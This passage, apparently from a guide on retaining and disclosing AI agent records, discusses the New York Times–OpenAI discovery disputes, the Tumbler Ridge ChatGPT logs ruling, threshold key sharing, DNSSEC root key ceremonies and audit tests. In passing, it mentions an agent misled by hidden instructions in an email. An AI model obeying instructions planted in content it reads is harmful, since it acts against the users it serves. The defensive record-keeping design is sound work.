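OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* also describes technical controls meant to stop the Times copying or printing conversations that aren't directly relevant. The newspapers had already examined OpenAI's training data in a sandbox, a controlled environment on OpenAI's own machines. In November 2024, they complained that OpenAI engineers had erased their programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI replied that the newspapers had asked for a change to the machine's set-up, had kept their searches on a temporary drive, and needed only to run them again. A reader who works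 on the custodian's machines should be able to back up their notes and search results elsewhere, even if they can't copy the records.

### The sanctions motion

OpenAI handed over the 20 million conversations in December 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. Wang called the data unusable, and in January OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions.

In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more conversations. They dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe them as recently discovered.

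On 9 July 2026, the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI. Their motion, News Plaintiffs (2026), alleges that OpenAI destroyed billions of conversations after the Times sued and kept deleting them after the May 2025 order. Some of the deleted chats were among the 20 million already chosen for the sample, and OpenAI replaced more than a million of them. It replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. The newspapers say these changes left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up news articles online.

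The motion also accuses OpenAI of hiding its ability to search. OpenAI's witness had told the court in 2025 that the company would have to build a search system from scratch. According to the newspapers, the company had already run such searches and held 78 million conversations with identifying details removed.

The newspapers want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that ChatGPT's logs contain substantial copying. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused them of trying to "rewrite history" and defended the time and money it had spent on producing evidence. OpenAI also called the disputed conduct routine, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). No ruling on the motion had appeared by early December. *Friends of the Court Flock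 to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein had also yet to decide whether training on the articles was fair use.

These are one side's accusations, and much of the supporting testimony is blacked out in the public copy of the motion. But the newspapers claim that OpenAI's witness admitted to taking no steps to comply with the preservation order, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of a secure store. Wang had said at a February hearing that whether OpenAI had complied was an "ongoing issue". If OpenAI had published regular hashes of an index of the store, the court could have checked for deletions without relying on a witness.

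OpenAI's claim that it couldn't find the relevant chats led to the production of millions of irrelevant ones. The vendor can avoid the same problem by indexing run identifiers and account numbers before it seals the records, so that a judge can order the production of a single run.

### The Tumbler Ridge chats

The newspapers' lawyers may read the 20 million conversations, but the public may not. A second case concerns the publication of records sealed by a court. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then took her own life. OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT account for worrying behaviour and banned it in June 2025, but had not told the police. She opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT.

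Survivors, victims' families and the British Columbia government are suing OpenAI and its head, Sam Altman, in California. Altman has apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that the company has since promised to get better at detecting banned users who return and to set up procedures for referring threats to the police.

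The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes how, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley answered OpenAI's arguments for keeping the chats under a court seal. OpenAI cited the Canadian police investigation, but the police had not asked for secrecy. It cited British Columbia's privacy law, but the province opposed sealing and nobody there had claimed a privacy interest in more than a month. It also relied on the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts what communications companies may disclose, but had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Corley found a blanket seal particularly inappropriate because the press had already revealed many of the chats.

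Judge Corley ordered publication on 8 December with narrow redactions. Advice on making weapons or explosives stays sealed for now, as the plaintiffs had asked. They also wanted to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, but Corley refused because ChatGPT's responses to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems are central to the case.

Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, adds that some identifying information will stay sealed and that the plaintiffs were due on 8 December to file new complaints quoting the chats at length. The parties had 14 days from the ruling to argue for keeping particular items sealed. Neither report mentions a stay or an appeal.

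OpenAI's case for secrecy is stronger than it appears in the ruling. People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and many may stop if a lawsuit after their death could lead newspapers to publish what they wrote. But OpenAI also had its own reason to want secrecy, because the chats are evidence of what its product told a future killer. Judges should be wary when a company's argument for a user's privacy also protects the company's reputation.

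### Does the Stored Communications Act cover a chatbot?

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 to protect email and data that people store with outside companies. Section 2702 of Title 18 of the US Code bars companies that offer such services to the public from disclosing the contents, with listed exceptions. A civil subpoena is not one of the exceptions, so litigants usually have to get emails from the people who sent or received them.

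The Act's wording doesn't fit chatbots well. Users send messages over the internet and the company stores them, which sounds like the services Congress had in mind. But users are writing to the company's own software, so the company is arguably the recipient, and a recipient may consent to disclosure. The Act's protection for stored data also covers only companies that aren't allowed to use the contents for anything beyond storage and processing, but OpenAI reads some chats to investigate abuse and uses some to improve its models.

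The Act was a weak basis for a court seal because it limits what a provider may disclose, and the plaintiffs already had the chats. Corley held only that OpenAI had failed to prove its point, and a district judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

The Act also generally requires police to get a warrant, based on probable cause, before a provider hands over stored messages. If other judges agreed that the Act doesn't apply, chatbot users would lose this safeguard and have to rely on the US Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches. Courts disagree about how far that protection covers information people have given to a company.

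### When the police ask, and when the company calls them

Police often don't need to request records from the company that holds them, because they find the conversations on a suspect's phone. Company disclosures are few but growing. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to authorities in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier.

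Section 2702 also lets a provider disclose contents to the authorities without a warrant if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The section doesn't require disclosure, so the provider has to decide. OpenAI's stated threshold for contacting the police is an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

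OpenAI's reports to police can be effective. When a ChatGPT user in Florida repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend, OpenAI told the FBI, and local police found that he had been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty in August 2026. In the Tumbler Ridge case, eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, and imminence is a poor test for a danger that takes that long to develop. With a lower threshold, OpenAI would report more such cases, but police would also go to the homes of people who were writing fiction or talking through an ugly thought. OpenAI doesn't say how often it makes such reports, so outsiders can't judge its current threshold.

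An agent vendor needs its own procedure for police officers who phone at night with an emergency request. In 2021, Apple and Meta gave customer data to hackers who had sent forged emergency police requests. The vendor should therefore call the officer back on the force's published number, get a written description of the danger, and open only the records that concern it. The access log should name both the officer and the employee. If opening the records requires two key holders, they need to be on call and to have agreed beforehand what counts as an emergency.

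Theft doesn't count as an emergency under section 2702. If the Act did apply to a vendor's records, the vendor would need another exception to give a bank's fraud desk the details of three suspicious payments at 02:26. The customer's consent is one such exception, and the vendor could include it in the contract.

### Key holders in several countries

Suppose the vendor keeps its share of a 2-of-3 key in Britain, the law firm is in Germany and the security company is in Canada. Using the key takes two shares, but no court in those countries can directly compel more than one holder.

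But a court with power over the vendor can order it to get help from the holders of the other shares and punish it for failing. The US Supreme Court held in 1987 that a foreign law against disclosure doesn't automatically excuse a company from producing evidence, although judges should weigh the other country's interests. Under the EU's data protection law, a foreign court's order to transfer personal data is enforceable only under an international agreement, unless another legal ground allows the transfer. The German law firm might have to break one country's law to comply with another country's court order. The court could instead ask a German court for help under the Hague Evidence Convention, but that can take months.

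Regulators can wait a long time for records even without a split key. According to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February for information that included the shooter's interactions with its applications. The company didn't comply. The commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered OpenAI to produce the information. OpenAI then asked a B.C. court to review the order. Meanwhile, the provincial government was suing in California, where the plaintiffs had enough of the chats to quote them at length.

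The vendor could reduce such delays by naming in its contracts the courts whose orders every holder will follow, as far as local law allows. Customers who fear those courts could then choose another vendor.

### The people an agent has read about

The rules on preservation, production and court seals apply to documents in general, so they carry over to agent records almost unchanged, though the size of the production may differ. The newspapers wanted to know how ChatGPT behaves across millions of conversations, whereas Northgate needs the record of one run. A claim on behalf of all 200 customers that the vendor's sender check never worked would be much more like the newspapers' case.

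Records may also be available from sources other than the vendor. A court can order the joinery firm to produce its own emails and payment records, however well the vendor has sealed its copies. In a lawsuit over social media addiction, defence lawyers obtained the teenage plaintiff's ChatGPT history.

Removing identifying details works less well for agent records, because in the invoice run it would mask the account numbers. Software could instead replace each number with a consistent label, so that a lawyer could still see that a payment went to "account B" while the supplier file lists "account A". Labels wouldn't conceal the carpenter's identity, because his colleagues would recognise him from the date of the Northgate delivery.

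Agent records may also let litigants get around the Stored Communications Act. The Act might protect an email held by the mail provider but not the copy in an agent's record. If so, a litigant could subpoena the agent vendor for a message that the mail provider would have to withhold. No court appears to have decided this question, and a vendor should raise it before producing anyone's email.

In the Tumbler Ridge ruling, the court treated the silence of people in British Columbia as a reason against secrecy. That was reasonable after months of news coverage, but the carpenter can't object to the release of a record he has never heard of. His silence shouldn't be treated as a reason against secrecy unless somebody has told him about the record. The vendor should check the requested items for people outside the case and tell the judge who they are, under seal if necessary. It should then ask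 for enough time to notify them before it hands anything over.

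## Maintaining and testing the arrangement

The joinery firm's vendor keeps its sealed records for two years. In that time a key holder may go out of business, the maker of the key hardware may discontinue it, and the program that displays old records may stop running on current computers. These problems may go unnoticed until someone asks for a record, so the vendor has to maintain and test the seal in the meantime.

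### The root key ceremonies

The best public example of long-term key maintenance comes from the internet's Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into computers' numerical addresses. The DNSSEC extension adds digital signatures so that software can detect forged answers, and the chain of signatures ends in a single root key. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), part of the non-profit ICANN, keeps this key at two sites, in California and Virginia, and uses it at ceremonies normally held every three months.

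IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) gives outsiders control over the root key's use. Each site has seven "crypto officers", who each hold the physical key to a deposit box containing a smart card. Activating the device that stores the root key requires three of the seven cards. Another seven people hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and restoring a backup that way requires five of them. None of these people may be affiliated with ICANN or with Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. The policy publishes the cards' PIN, 11223344 for all of them, so the security depends on the boxes, the people and the witnesses. IANA also publishes each ceremony's script and streams the event, so anyone can check the steps as they happen.

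Some of these rules would suit the vendor, including the requirements that every backup holder prove once a year that they still have their share and that each site have a spare set of working equipment. But IANA only has to be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice, and an investigator can't wait that long.

### A safe that would not open

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in California, routine maintenance revealed that one of the safes would not open. IANA said the fault did not endanger the contents (*Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed*, 2020), and that it could move the ceremony to its replica site in Virginia (Davies, *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, 2020). According to The Register (2020), a locksmith spent two full working days drilling out the lock. By 15 February the safe was open, and IANA rescheduled the ceremony for midnight UTC (Davies, *Root KSK Ceremony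 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*, 2020), just over three days late.

The pandemic kept the crypto officers at home for the next ceremony, in April. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) describes the plan, in which four of them sent their deposit box keys to staff who would stand in for them. The ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of three, in case the next one could not be held. IANA gave up some of the separation between key holders to keep the system running, because one organisation's staff held enough keys for a quorum that day.

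If officers can't attend the ceremony, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) now allows staff to postpone it, have the officers' keys sent by courier in tamper-evident packaging, or drill the deposit boxes and film themselves doing it. If the root key itself is lost, IANA makes a new one.

The vendor has neither of the last two options, because drilling doesn't recover a lost share of a threshold key and a new key can't decrypt old records. It also has no quarterly ceremony to reveal faults, so it has to schedule its own checks.

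### Replacing a key holder

Suppose the law firm, holder 2 in the vendor's 2-of-3 scheme, is closing and an accounting firm will replace it. If the law firm handed over its share, it could keep a copy. Resharing instead gives every holder a new share of the same private key. The public key doesn't change, so the vendor doesn't have to re-encrypt anything.

In the earlier example with small numbers, the secret is 7, the arithmetic is modulo 11, and holders 1 and 3 have the shares 10 and 5.

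1. Each multiplies their share by their Lagrange weight, 7 for holder 1 and 5 for holder 3. The results leave 4 and 3, which add up to the secret.
2. Holder 1 picks a random line that starts at 4, such as 4 + 2z. Holder 3 picks one that starts at 3, such as 3 + 6z.
3. Each sends every member of the new group one point on their line. The accounting firm, at z = 2, receives 8 and 4 and adds them to get a share of 1.
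4. The three new shares are 4, 1 and 9. They lie on the line 7 + 8z, so the secret is still 7, though nobody has calculated it.

The law firm's old share, 2, is not on the new line and is useless with any of the new shares.

*Verifiable Secret Redistribution for Archive Systems*, by Wong, Wang and Wing, presents a protocol of this kind for archives. The protocol can also change the threshold and the number of holders. drand's *Concepts* describes the same operation in a network whose members jointly produce public random numbers. Members can join and leave without changing the network's public key.

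Resharing has two weaknesses. It needs a quorum of the old holders, so a 2-of-3 scheme with an empty seat fails if either remaining holder loses their share. If each has a 5% chance a year of losing it for good, leaving the seat empty for a year creates an almost 10% risk of losing the whole archive. The old shares also still work with each other. If holder 1 forgets to erase the old share of 10, someone who obtains it and the law firm's old share of 2 can open everything. Nobody can prove that a share has been erased everywhere.

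### Changing the key itself

Resharing doesn't help if a thief already has a quorum of shares, because it doesn't change the secret. The vendor then needs a new key.

The vendor already creates new keys each month for new records. But it must keep each old key until the records encrypted under it expire, so replacing one holder means resharing 4,800 keys. IANA has fewer keys to maintain because its root key only makes signatures and has no use once a new key replaces it. IANA keeps the old key for 30 days, then destroys it at the next ceremony at each site. Its policy forbids archiving the key.

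To move an old record to a new key, a quorum unwraps the record's entry key inside a secure device, which wraps it again under the new public key. The emails don't change. This protects only the vendor's copy, since a thief who copied the archive earlier can still use the old key on the stolen copy.

Hardware sometimes forces a key change. In April 2023, according to ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024), IANA learned that the maker of its key storage devices was ending production with no successor. The devices could not transfer the root key to another manufacturer's hardware, so replacing them meant changing the key. The new key took over on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports that ICANN declared the change complete four days later but was still assessing reports of affected systems. ICANN's *Preparing for the Root Zone KSK Rollover*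 (2026) says the original plan was to change the key every three years. The pandemic and the new hardware helped extend that interval to eight years.

An archive key stuck in a discontinued device would be more serious, because the vendor would have to rewrap every entry key before the last device failed. Before buying a device, the vendor should check that a key share can move to another make. It should also check that the device keeps its contents through long periods without power, which was one of ICANN's criteria.

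### Old formats and quantum computers

A decrypted record is useless if nobody can read the file. The supplier file, for example, may be in the format of an accounting program the joinery firm has since replaced. The vendor should store each record with a description of every file format in it, the encryption method and the key's identifier, and should keep its own logs in plain text. If it converts an email to a newer format, it should also keep the original, because conversion can remove the hidden instructions that misled the agent. It also needs to keep the old viewing program and run it on an isolated computer, because old software has known security flaws.

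Encryption can also become easier to break over time. A powerful enough quantum computer could calculate the private key from an ElGamal public key and use it to unwrap the entry keys. It would not break Shamir's method of sharing a secret or, if the keys are long enough, the conventional cipher that encrypts the entries. The carpenter may still want his operation kept private in 2040, but a thief can copy the sealed records now and decrypt them if such a computer is built, even if the vendor deletes its own copy after two years.

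The vendor should therefore start with new records. It should wrap each entry key so that opening it takes both an ElGamal key and a key for ML-KEM, a quantum-resistant method that NIST standardised in 2024. The record then stays sealed unless both methods fail. The vendor should rewrap the older records next.

Splitting an ML-KEM key for threshold decryption is harder than splitting an ElGamal key. *Pivot* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2026) presents a scheme designed to resist quantum computers that supports refreshing and resharing, but it computes a keyed function rather than decrypting. A log writer that used it would have to request a key from a quorum every time it saved an entry. For now, the vendor could split the ElGamal key among the holders and keep the ML-KEM key in a single hardware module. A thief who stole the ML-KEM key would still need a quorum until someone builds a large quantum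 computer.

### Destroying a record by erasing its key

When the retention period ends, the vendor destroys the monthly key, which also makes any backups it missed unreadable. In a 2-of-3 scheme, at least two holders have to erase their shares, including any they kept from before a resharing. The vendor must also destroy any other key that opens the same entries, such as the emergency key for payment orders.

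The aiAuthZ gateway blanks old content while keeping its hash chain intact. Kodathala calls this "crypto-erasure", but the gateway doesn't destroy a key. It encrypts everything under one master key, which must be kept because newer rows depend on it. Anyone with that key and last week's backup could still read a row that the gateway blanked today. The vendor should use a separate key for each customer and month, and destroy that key as well as blanking the content.

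Even destroying the key leaves some copies readable. A reviewer may have exported an email as a PDF or kept its entry key, and a court may have received the whole run. The access log lists the exports, so the vendor can at least ask for them back. Backups of the key are harder to deal with, because a copy made in case the key is lost also survives when the key is destroyed. IANA limits this problem by keeping each site's backups on two cards or devices in numbered, sealed bags, so it knows exactly what to destroy.

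A legal hold suspends destruction while the record may be needed for a lawsuit or an investigation. The vendor has to send the hold to every key holder, because any two of them could otherwise erase their shares on schedule. The deletion software should check the list of holds just before it acts, and stop if it can't reach the list.

If Northgate sues in the 23rd month, keeping the joinery firm's key for the month of the fraud would keep every run from that month readable. If Northgate and the court agree to a narrower hold, a quorum can rewrap the entry keys for the run at issue under a separate hold key and let the monthly key expire. Before it expires, someone should confirm that the hold key opens the run, because a mistake could not be fixed afterwards. The hold also needs an owner and a review date, or the run may stay in the archive indefinitely.

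### Four tests for an auditor

IANA (2026) announced that the audit of the root key for the period to November 2025 was the sixteenth in a row without an exception. If the audits were annual, one of them covered the year the safe jammed. A clean audit can show that people followed the rules, but not that every lock will open, so the vendor's auditor should test the locks.

The first test is to open a planted record. The auditor has the agent process an invented email containing a known sentence, lets the normal software seal the record, and asks for it to be opened months later. The holders must use their real key shares, because a test key would work even if a holder had lost their share, as one did in the IACR election. The recovered text must match the original exactly and arrive within the deadline. The auditor should plant a new record whenever the format changes. Since each customer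 and month has a separate key, opening one record is little evidence that the other 4,799 keys still work, so the holders should also use software to prove that they still have a share of each.

In the second test, the auditor attempts an unauthorised opening, again using a planted record so that nobody is exposed if it succeeds. An administrator takes the reviewer's role, an engineer relabels an email as a scaffolding log, and somebody phones a key holder and claims that the approval is on its way. Each attempt should fail, appear in the access log and alert a person who acts on the alert. An arrangement that refuses the attempt but prompts no investigation passes only part of the test, because a real intruder would try again.

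For the third test, the auditor tells two of the three key holders not to respond. The opening should fail. If it succeeds, someone has a copy of a share that they shouldn't have. The engineer should still be able to pause the agent and use the emergency key to open payment orders. The auditor times how long the vendor takes to reach the absent holders' deputies, if there are any. In a 3-of-5 scheme, the opening should succeed without delay even when two holders don't respond.

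Finally, the auditor traces two real openings from request to resealing. For each, they check that approval came before the opening, the reader saw only the named items, the right people received notice, and the system resealed the items. The auditor should pick one opening from the vendor's access log and the other from a key holder's own records, which may show an opening that the vendor never logged.

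### One quarter in figures

Tests show whether the arrangement can work, and four measures show how well it works from day to day. Time to open is the time between a complete request and readable text. The emergency share is the proportion of openings that used break-glass access. The on-time review rate is the proportion of emergency openings reviewed by the end of the next working day. The last measure is the number of fields people opened divided by the number they needed. A field counts as needed if it supported a finding or ruled out an explanation.

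In this invented quarter, the vendor's staff opened records 260 times, 39 of them in an emergency.

| Measure | Result | Detail behind it | Likely fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to open, ordinary requests | Median 5 hours, but 22 of 221 took over three working days | 18 of the 22 were waiting for the security company's share | The software asked one outside holder instead of both |
| Emergency share | 39 of 260, or 15% | 26 were for payment orders after a flag at night | The normal tiers lack a permission that engineers often need |
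| Reviewed on time | 27 of 39, or 69% | 10 of the 12 late reviews fell in one fortnight | The reviewer was on leave and had no deputy |
| Fields opened per field needed | 1,430 ÷ 520, or 2.75 | Emails 600 ÷ 60, or 10; everything else 830 ÷ 460, or 1.8 | Reviewers request batches of emails instead of named ones |

Judging by the totals alone would have led to the wrong repairs. Overwork does not explain the 69% review rate, because the vendor had set aside 130 hours and 39 reviews of 45 minutes take about 29. Automatic access to payment orders after a flag would turn 26 of the emergencies into ordinary openings and reduce the emergency share to 5%.

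A good score can also be misleading. The time to open will fall if key holders approve every request without reading it, and the share of emergency openings will fall if engineers borrow a reviewer's login. Reviewers can't always tell in advance which email matters, so a ratio of exactly one field opened per field needed probably means that they mark everything they open as needed.

The auditor should also compare the number of entry keys the holders released with the number in the vendor's access log. If the holders recorded 1,212 and the log only 1,211, the key missing from the log deserves more attention than any percentage in the table.
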